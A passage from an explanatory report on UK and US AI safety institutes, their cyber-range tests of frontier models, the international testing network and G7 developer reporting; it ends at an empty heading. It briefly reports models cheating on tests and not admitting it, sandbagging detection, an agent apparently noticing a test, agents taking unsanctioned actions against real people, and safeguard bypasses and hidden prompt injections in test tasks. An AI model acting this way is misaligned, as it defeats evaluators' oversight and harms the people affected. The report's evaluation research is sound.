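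| Cyber tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, "technical non-expert" | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK, "cybersecurity apprentice" | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |

The differences are smaller than they look. Sonnet scored 36% on the apprentice tasks by solving 5 of 14, one more than its predecessor. The standard error, the institutes' measure of how much a score might change with a different selection of tasks, is about 13 percentage points for a result like this. On Cybench, Sonnet finished one task behind the best comparison model, so its cyber ability seems roughly level with that of models already on sale. o1 had a clearer lead on Cybench, solving 18 of the 40 tasks against 14, but it did worse than the best comparison model on the easiest British tasks.

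In biology, Sonnet did slightly better than the human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had the programming tool, and about as well as they did on questions about tables. It was significantly weaker in the other three categories. The US testers noted that multiple-choice scores become less informative once a model reaches expert level, and that studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help would show more. Their tests covered ordinary biological research, not knowledge of weapons. The UK institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings, so readers could not compare the two. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two institutes had run "separate but complementary tests".

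The institutes also got past some of Sonnet's safeguards, and expected that users with more time would do so more thoroughly. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the biology and safeguard results revealed "significant shortcomings" and showed why the institutes' work mattered. The safeguard results justify the concern better than the biology results do, since the model performed well below the experts in three of the five biology categories.

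### What a short test can miss

When the institutes test a model before release, the developer is still changing it. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so staff had to adapt their software and rerun all the tests. They warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version.

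After a model is released, users have months to find what testers missed in a limited period. The institutes also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, so a determined attacker could afford many more attempts. In 2026, AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, because the testers may have stopped too early.

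High scores need checking as well. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating had tried to cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task properly. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, so testers have to read records of the agents' work before they can trust a score, and a short test does not leave time for this. Results would also be misleading if a model deliberately did badly to hide an ability, and in December 2025 the institute published a study of ten ways to detect this.

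### Chinese models after release

Neither institute needs permission to test a model that anyone can download, such as the open-weight models from leading Chinese developers. They can take as long as they like and publish what they find, but they cannot warn anyone before release.

The US institute, by then called CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai in July 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but lagged behind the leading American models, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The assessment also covers Z.ai's revenue, stock market listing and value, which fits one of the institute's stated purposes, to give the government a clear view of international competition in AI.

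AISI, the British institute, tested only cyber skills and found a similar gap. GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that this result did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jump by the best closed ones. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, also Chinese, found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. The findings agree reasonably well, though each estimate depends on the choice of tasks.

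If an open model reaches the same level within months, testing a closed model before release and adding safeguards protects the public for only about that long. One possible remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The G7 included this measure in its draft principles and then dropped it. In October 2026 AISI reported that it worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

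### Simulated attacks on company networks

By 2025 the capture-the-flag challenges had become too simple. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that they lacked realism and complexity and did not properly represent defenders' monitoring. The UK institute therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out an attack from beginning to end.

Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network with weak defences. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag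 tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the range had no active defenders or security monitoring. Testers could therefore say that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but Quinn noted at Digit that they could not determine whether it could do the same to a well-defended one.

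OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish a range later that April. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete, measured in an expert's working time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By this point the models had exhausted the institute's shorter tasks, which made its forecasts less reliable.

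### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with three separate networks, protected administrator accounts and automatic protection on its computers. The designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research network without guidance.

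The designers of the cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian.

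Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both are small sums for a criminal group. The five hours that some headlines gave for the newer model was its fastest run.

The testers attached several caveats to the result:

- They had switched off the models' safeguards, which remain active for the public.
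- The network had automatic protection but no human security team, and no AI system that responded to the attack.
- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services.

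Of these, the mistake in the set-up matters most for the claim that the models broke into a hardened network, because they started from roughly the position of an attacker who had already got past the outer defences. The institute plans to test both starting positions in the next version. But it also called the results a lower bound on what the models can do, because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could help them do more.

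The private evaluator Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra in September and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both evaluators' findings can be true because they used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. A government that wants to act on such results needs to know exactly which defences were in place.

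### How much ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but a model with a true rate of 15% or 50% could easily produce the same result by chance. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should include the true rate about 95% of the time. Wilson's formula works well for small samples:

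(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.3), n is the number of attempts (10) and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The result is 0.356 ± 0.248, so the true rate probably lies between about 11% and 60%. The same formula gives the ranges for the other results.

| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
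| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones (May 2026) | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower (May 2026) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy (December 2026) | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy (December 2026) | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

Three successes are enough to show that the model can complete the attack, which may be the most important fact for a security agency. At a success rate of 11%, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once, and at 60% the chance rises to 99%. In a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the attacker may not get five attempts.

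Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The evidence that the newer version was better comes mainly from its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. Testers would need about 90 attempts with each model to reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 50% one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives a cost of about $85 for a long range test with Claude Opus 4.6, so 90 attempts would cost less than $8,000. Newer models may cost several times more, but a national institute could still afford larger samples for the results that matter most.

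The intervals also cover only chance variation on one network, The Last Ones. Even a thousand successes there would not show how the model would perform against a company with a security team on duty.

### What changed because of a test

Some tests have led to fixes. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US institute had found security weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent product, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day of the report. In December 2025 the UK government claimed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that its institute was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used, but it did not list the fixes.

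Such examples are rare because most results stay private. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and later stopped publishing its findings. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these tests found problems or how the developers responded.

Releases that a developer delayed because of an institute's test are harder to find. Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview when the UK institute published its results. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, although the UK institute had found it about as capable as Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* contrasted the two companies' decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* warned that Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability,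 based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Private findings from an institute may have influenced any of these decisions, but the companies did not say so.

Sceptics complain instead that the warnings were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the public version of GPT-5.5 had its safeguards on, and the institutes usually measure what a model can do without them.

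The UK institute also had to change its own methods. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do under the conditions a capable attacker would have. The exercise involved seven models and 122 runs. On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. It ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

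Peter Haigh, a senior technical officer at the National Cyber Security Centre, said the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. As Infosecurity Magazine reports, he told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to take offline any old systems they could not monitor. He also expected open models with abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027, and advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

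## April 2024 to 2026: The institutes form an international network

The British and American governments signed an agreement in spring 2024 that allowed their institutes to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together late that year. Within eight months of signing, they had also brought eight other members into a wider network.

### The UK–US memorandum

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of governments' intentions that is usually not legally binding. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to do research together, explore staff exchanges and share information "across the breadth of their activities".

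The last promise was limited because any sharing had to comply with national laws and contracts. An institute that has accepted a developer's confidentiality terms may need the developer's consent before showing its findings to the other government. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently consented for the joint tests of late 2024, which went further than the minimum in the memorandum.

The two governments also promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The same month, the EU and the United States announced that the European Commission's AI Office and the US institute would develop evaluation tools together, according to the Atlantic Council. Britain also made arrangements with Canada and France. Each new pair of institutes needed a separate negotiation, so a group agreement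 was a logical next step.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) says their steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and building tests together.

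The Network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as its first chair. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not among the first members, so these two G7 countries take part only through the EU. Kenya joined without having signed. The other members from outside the G7 are Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

Shortly before the launch, CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared the members in a Microsoft-funded paper, *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Most had annual budgets of around $10 million, while the UK institute had about £50 million. The more established institutes employed 20 to 30 people. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would found an institute.

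| Member | Body | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK institute, in the science ministry | Tests models, some before release |
| United States | US institute, in NIST | Tests models, some before release; writes voluntary guidance |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute at Nanyang Technological University | Tests models and builds testing tools |
| South Korea | Institute inside ETRI, a state-funded research organisation | Research and testing |
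| Japan | Institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Coordinates ministries; guidance and testing |
| France | INESIA, founded in 2025 | Coordinates existing public laboratories |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, under the innovation ministry | Coordinates and funds research |
| Australia | A ministry at the launch; an AI Safety Institute by 2026 | Coordinates work by national and university researchers |
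| Kenya | Government representatives; no institute at the launch | Contributes tasks and language expertise |
| European Union | The European Commission's AI Office | Tests models and enforces the AI Act |

The Commission is the only member that regulates AI developers. CSIS saw this as an advantage for Washington, because American officials could argue for their preferred testing methods before the Commission applied its own to American companies. But a developer that voluntarily lets the UK institute test a model may worry about what British officials tell the Commission, which can fine the developer.

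### What the members promised

In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), members chose four areas of work:

- Research: advancing knowledge of the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems, and sharing the most relevant results.
- Testing: building common best practices, possibly through joint exercises and by sharing results from tests at home.
- Guidance: developing shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
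- Inclusion: sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development.

Each item begins with "We plan to" and includes the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". No member has to join an exercise or has a right to see another's results. When Britain lost early access to new models in autumn 2026, the statement did not entitle it to the US institute's findings. The members also did not set up a common budget or a procedure for making binding decisions. Incident monitoring, which had been on the Seoul list, is not among the four areas.

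At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video that AI has produced, but none of the money was for the Network itself. About $7 million came from the American, Australian and South Korean governments, which would spend it through their own programmes. The rest came from foundations and from a fund that AI developers and philanthropists had set up together. The largest American contribution was to come from USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration began to dismantle two months later.

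### One model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They knew the tests were too easy to reveal much about the model. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams wanted to study the process of testing together. They got different scores on two of the tests.

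| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

For the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their first scores were 6.5 percentage points apart. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gaps to two details: how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and how much text it let the model write. If the software cuts a model off before it finishes reasoning, it marks the answer wrong even if the reasoning was sound. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score came into line with the others.

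Reading comprehension was a different problem, because the teams had deliberately written different instructions. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the British gave basic instructions and no examples. The scores, which combine how much of the model's answer was correct with how much of the correct answer it gave, differed by more than nine points. The gap came from a difference in method rather than a mistake, since the Americans had measured how the model performs with careful help and the British how it performs with very little. A reader who saw only the scores might think the governments had tested different models.

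The teams discussed registering their methods before a test and reporting the range of scores that different instructions produce. The American team also ran a third test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may explain part of the gap.

### Ten languages and a machine judge

The second exercise was about languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The results came out in February 2025, when France hosted the next AI summit.

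*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how network members tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili. Members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and ways to get around safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. A third AI model judged each answer, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

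On average, the human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and in most languages they worked worst against attempts to bypass them. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. These figures are only indicative, because the testers ran the tests once in each language and most languages had few reviewers.

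The members learned more from the exercise about the AI judge, which disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common disagreement arose when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge treated the warning as sufficient. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model advised consulting a professional but also listed what the test would need. The judge passed this answer, but the human reviewer rejected it because it seemed to encourage the user.

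Some prompts tested whether a model would help infringe copyright, and Canada's reviewers found that the correct answers depend on the law where the user lives. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A single answer key therefore cannot work for every member, even with better translation.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

Members tested AI agents in the third exercise, which they published in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two parts. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other on cybersecurity.

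In the part on fraud and data leaks, the testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but had a hostile instruction hidden in a file or web page, or were vague enough that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. On average, the models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks, far below the pass rates in the second exercise.

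These low rates partly reflect failures that were not dangerous, such as refusing a harmless task or using a tool wrongly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The simulated tools also caused problems. For example, agents used search commands that work on the real GitHub, a code-sharing site, but the simulation did not recognise them. One agent created a fake identity as instructed, then advised using "such simulations" responsibly, so it may have noticed the test and behaved differently as a result. The AI judges were also less reliable than before and disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

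Individual members varied the set-up to see which choices mattered. The instructions asked the AI judge to identify the type of task, which the French testers already knew, so they wrote a version without that step. South Korean testers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and found no significant effect on the agents' safety. They also found that larger models generally did better, with one unexplained exception.

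In the cybersecurity part, the UK institute, the European Commission's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two public sets of hacking challenges. The teams started from the same set-up, then each varied some of the settings. The choice of challenge set affected the scores more than any setting did. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, while a higher temperature worsened one model's performance and did not affect the other's. Repeating each task more than five times did little to reduce the uncertainty in the average scores. That finding applies to averages over dozens of tasks, not to a single long attack such as The Last Ones.

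The testers also found that doubling the agents' computing limit barely helped. This result may be out of date, since the UK institute found in 2026 that larger limits change what newer agents can achieve. A common method for testing agents would therefore need regular revision.

The United States does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise, although it chaired the Network at its launch. The reports do not explain its absence, and the mission statement did not require the United States to explain it to the other members. The testers used American software to run one of the sets of hacking challenges, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists American representatives at the Vancouver meeting.

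### A new name in San Diego

In early December 2025, members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development, but does not explain why the network removed "safety" from its name. The British and American institutes had both dropped the word from their names earlier that year.

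The new name accurately describes the members' joint work, since all three exercises were about methods and the testers themselves played down the results. But "safety" had also expressed a purpose. In 2024 the members wanted to help governments understand risks "in order to minimize harm", whereas by 2026 they presented their work as a way to build trust and support "confident adoption". Both aims need sound tests, but sometimes of different things. For example, a company adopting a chatbot will ask whether it answers customers correctly, while a security agency will ask whether it helps attackers.

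Britain's main job as coordinator was to turn what members had learned into written guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members had agreed on. For example, testers should decide what they are evaluating for before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, give the uncertainty of each result and consider different languages and cultures. NIST, the American standards agency, also announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, a sign that the United States was still taking part.

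Members could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them.

### The best-practice document

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), credited to NAAIMES, the Network's new initials. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark.

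Some of its advice comes from problems in the joint exercises. Testers who compare models should always score them in the same way, but they may instruct each model differently to find the best it can do. They should check a sample of an AI judge's verdicts against human ones. They should also refine their instructions on one set of questions and take the final score from a separate set. Otherwise, they can tailor the instructions to the particular questions, and the score will exaggerate what the model can do. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for refining and 20–30% for the score.

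The document does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. It also excludes tests of agents, although some of its advice applies to them, so governments cannot yet use it as a common method for running simulated network attacks like Zero Energy. The members also left out the interpretation of results, even though in 2024 they had given "interpreting tests" as the example of their work on guidance.

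They were open about three questions that they could not answer:

- Which items should an evaluator with a small budget put first?
- Does a cheaper version of a test, using less computing power, still count as good practice?
- How can anyone measure whether a model has recognised a test if it does not mention this?

Individual members have since tried to answer some of the questions raised in San Diego, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises their papers. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to work out first which decision the test will inform and which results would change it. The Canadian institute argues for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass safeguards. The Network's next subject is AI agents.

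### Britain and Australia

Governments have continued to sign bilateral agreements alongside the Network. In Canberra on 25 May 2026, British and Australian ministers signed a memorandum under which their institutes would share information on the most capable models, compare ways of evaluating them and consider exchanging staff. The UK government's announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, emphasizes cyberattacks in particular.

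Australia already belonged to the Network, so it must have expected a bilateral agreement to add something. One likely reason is confidentiality, since a finding about how to make a model attack a company's computer network is easier to share with one close ally than with nine other members, one of which is a regulator. The British and American tests of unreleased models also took place outside the Network.

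### Is shared measurement enough?

Before the Network launched, CSIS argued that it should concentrate on measurement. Governments will never agree on how much risk to accept, but they can agree on how to measure it, and each can then set its own limit on the same scale. Carmakers and airlines already work under rules of this kind. Without a common scale, a developer might have to prove its model is safe in ten different ways for ten governments. The institutes' technical staff could also help define terms that the G7's code of conduct leaves vague.

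The joint exercises support this argument. Three competent teams got different scores for the same model, and they could find the cause only by reading one another's code. Shared methods could also gain some legal force through the EU. Developers can show compliance with the AI Act by following a code of practice that requires reproducible evaluations, and the Commission helps write the Network's guidance on how to run evaluations.

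But agreed methods are useful only to someone who has a model to test, and membership gives no government access to unreleased models. Most of the developers are in the United States and China. The American and British institutes have the best access, and they may keep what they learn to themselves. CSIS also warned that the members had no clear goals and no agreed way of making decisions. They have since produced exercises and guidance without settling how to decide, but no member has to act on these. Without an agreed process, they would find it much harder to resolve a dispute over whether a dangerous model should be on sale.

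China's absence is the other main weakness. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out before the launch that China was not included, although it had attended the summit at Bletchley Park. CSIS suggested admitting only countries with enough expertise to contribute, because a larger group would find it harder to agree. China would easily qualify, so the obstacles to its membership are political. For instance, other governments may not want to discuss the weaknesses of American models with Chinese officials.

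The Network can achieve some of its purposes without China. Its guidance is public, so Chinese evaluators can use it. Members can also test Chinese open models, but only after release.

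## July 2024 to 2026: Developers report on how they follow the G7 code

While the testing institutes were learning to compare their scores, the G7 looked for a way to find out whether developers followed its code of conduct. It decided to ask them in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers.

### The pilot

In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD for tools to monitor the code but did not specify what kind. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from a task force of 17 organisations, and G7 leaders backed the plan at their June summit in Apulia, Italy.

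The OECD tested the draft from 19 July to 6 September 2024, although the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI systems. None came from France or Italy. The G7 kept the answers confidential so that participants could be frank.

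According to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), participants liked the draft's broad coverage and its close fit with the code. Most of their criticisms concerned the form itself. Several of the problems outlasted the pilot, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, found when they studied the first 24 public reports for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

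| What participants wanted | Organisations, out of 20 | What happened in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer repetitive questions | 14 | About a third of reports still relied on references back to earlier answers |
| Bullet points and links in answers | 13 | Companies used both, and a third of reports linked heavily to outside pages |
| Clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | No page limit; reports ran from 9 to 60 pages |
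| Explanations of terms such as "unreasonable risks" | 9 | The term stayed in the first question, and participants asked again for a glossary |
| Better alignment with other voluntary schemes | 6 | The OECD aligned the questions with several schemes; participants wanted more |
| Clarity about who would see the answers | 6 | The OECD publishes every answer in full |

Four of the six organisations in the last row worried about revealing confidential information. The OECD responded by telling companies to leave such information out. This removes the risk for companies, but their reports then lack much of what an outsider would need to judge the companies' security or their tests for weapons-related abilities.

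### Who reported

The G7 finalised the questionnaire in December 2024, and the OECD opened it on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had already promised to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD (2025) asked for the first reports by 15 April and invited companies to update them every year. Twelve of the thirteen had published their reports by 23 April, and Amazon followed at the end of October.

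The OECD published 19 reports in the first batch and had 25 by the end of December. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, which had all attended the testing session at Bletchley Park, did not report in this round. Chinese developers could not report, because an organisation has to be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a place that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China is none of these.

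Almost anyone in those countries could take part. The G7 wrote its code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but the OECD's definition of an advanced system covers most software that makes predictions or decisions. One of the first 25 reports came from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, and others came from consultancies with fewer than ten employees.

### The questionnaire

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains 39 questions in seven sections:

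- Risk identification and evaluation (eight questions). Organisations describe how they classify risks, how they test a system before it leaves development, and whether they use outside experts and reports of incidents elsewhere.
- Risk management and information security (eight). This section covers what organisations do about the risks they find, and how they deal with bias, copyright and privacy. It also asks about access to model weights, the frequency of security reviews and any programme to detect insider threats.
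- Transparency reporting (five). Organisations explain what they publish about a system's abilities and limits, how often they update it, and whether it includes evaluation and red-teaming results. They also describe the sources of their training data, "as appropriate".
- Organisational governance and incident management (eight). The topics are staff training, internal records of incidents, and what organisations tell others when something goes wrong.
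- Content authentication (two). Organisations describe how users can tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and any use of watermarks or labels.
- Research on safety and risks to society (four). This includes work on disinformation and on AI's environmental costs.
- Human and global interests (four). Organisations give examples of education projects and of AI work that supports the United Nations' development goals.

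The security questions are the most concrete because they cover things an organisation either has or lacks, such as an insider threat programme. Many of the others begin with "Does your organization", so a company can easily answer yes and add a reassuring sentence. On privacy, for example, Bogen and colleagues found that companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. The OECD does not ask for test scores or for examples of tests that led a company to delay a release.

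### What OpenAI's report shows

OpenAI's first report, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed on 15 April 2025, describes the company's practices in some detail. OpenAI said its internal rules required sufficient safeguards before it released a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and before it further developed a model with "Critical" capability. Before launching GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who had access to successive versions of the model over several months. It also hired SpecterOps, which later helped the UK institute build Zero Energy, to attack its own networks.

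Some of these statements can be checked. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American and British institutes, and the institutes' joint December 2024 report on o1 confirms this for at least one model.

OpenAI's other answers gave little detail. It answered "yes" when asked whether it used incident reports to identify risks, but gave no example. It listed the kinds of measurement it used, such as how often its systems flag a model's output, but gave no figures. It named the two institutes as testers but did not describe what they had found or what it had changed as a result. Its most detailed example, GPT-4o, was almost a year old by then, so readers could not tell whether testers had as much time with newer models.

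OpenAI wrote in its report that it made voluntary agreements with both the American and British institutes in August 2024. The American announcement that month mentioned the British institute only as a partner in giving feedback. OpenAI may have signed a separate agreement with Britain or simply described the arrangement loosely. Its report does not make clear which, and the difference matters for comparing the two institutes.

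### Two answers to the same question

The first question asks how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI said it sorted risks by type, judged them by likelihood and impact, and then divided them into those it could accept, those it had to reduce, and those that required it to redesign or abandon the plan. It also listed areas of particular concern, including cyberattacks and unfair treatment of some groups of users.

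Anthropic (2025) answered the same question by referring readers to a section of its website, the Transparency Hub. It answered the next question in the same way.

The answers do not show that OpenAI takes risk more seriously than Anthropic. Anthropic's website may have contained more detail than OpenAI's answer. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to a table by Bogen and colleagues, and these lengths mainly reflect how each company chose to fill in the form. OpenAI sorted risks by "defined risk thresholds" but did not give the thresholds, so its answer names the categories without showing where one ends and the next begins. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defined an unreasonable risk.

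Another drawback of Anthropic's approach is that a company can rewrite or delete a web page, so someone who follows the link a year later may not see what it said in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies put the information in the report itself, even if this means copying it from elsewhere, so that readers can see what changes from year to year.

### What the first reports had in common

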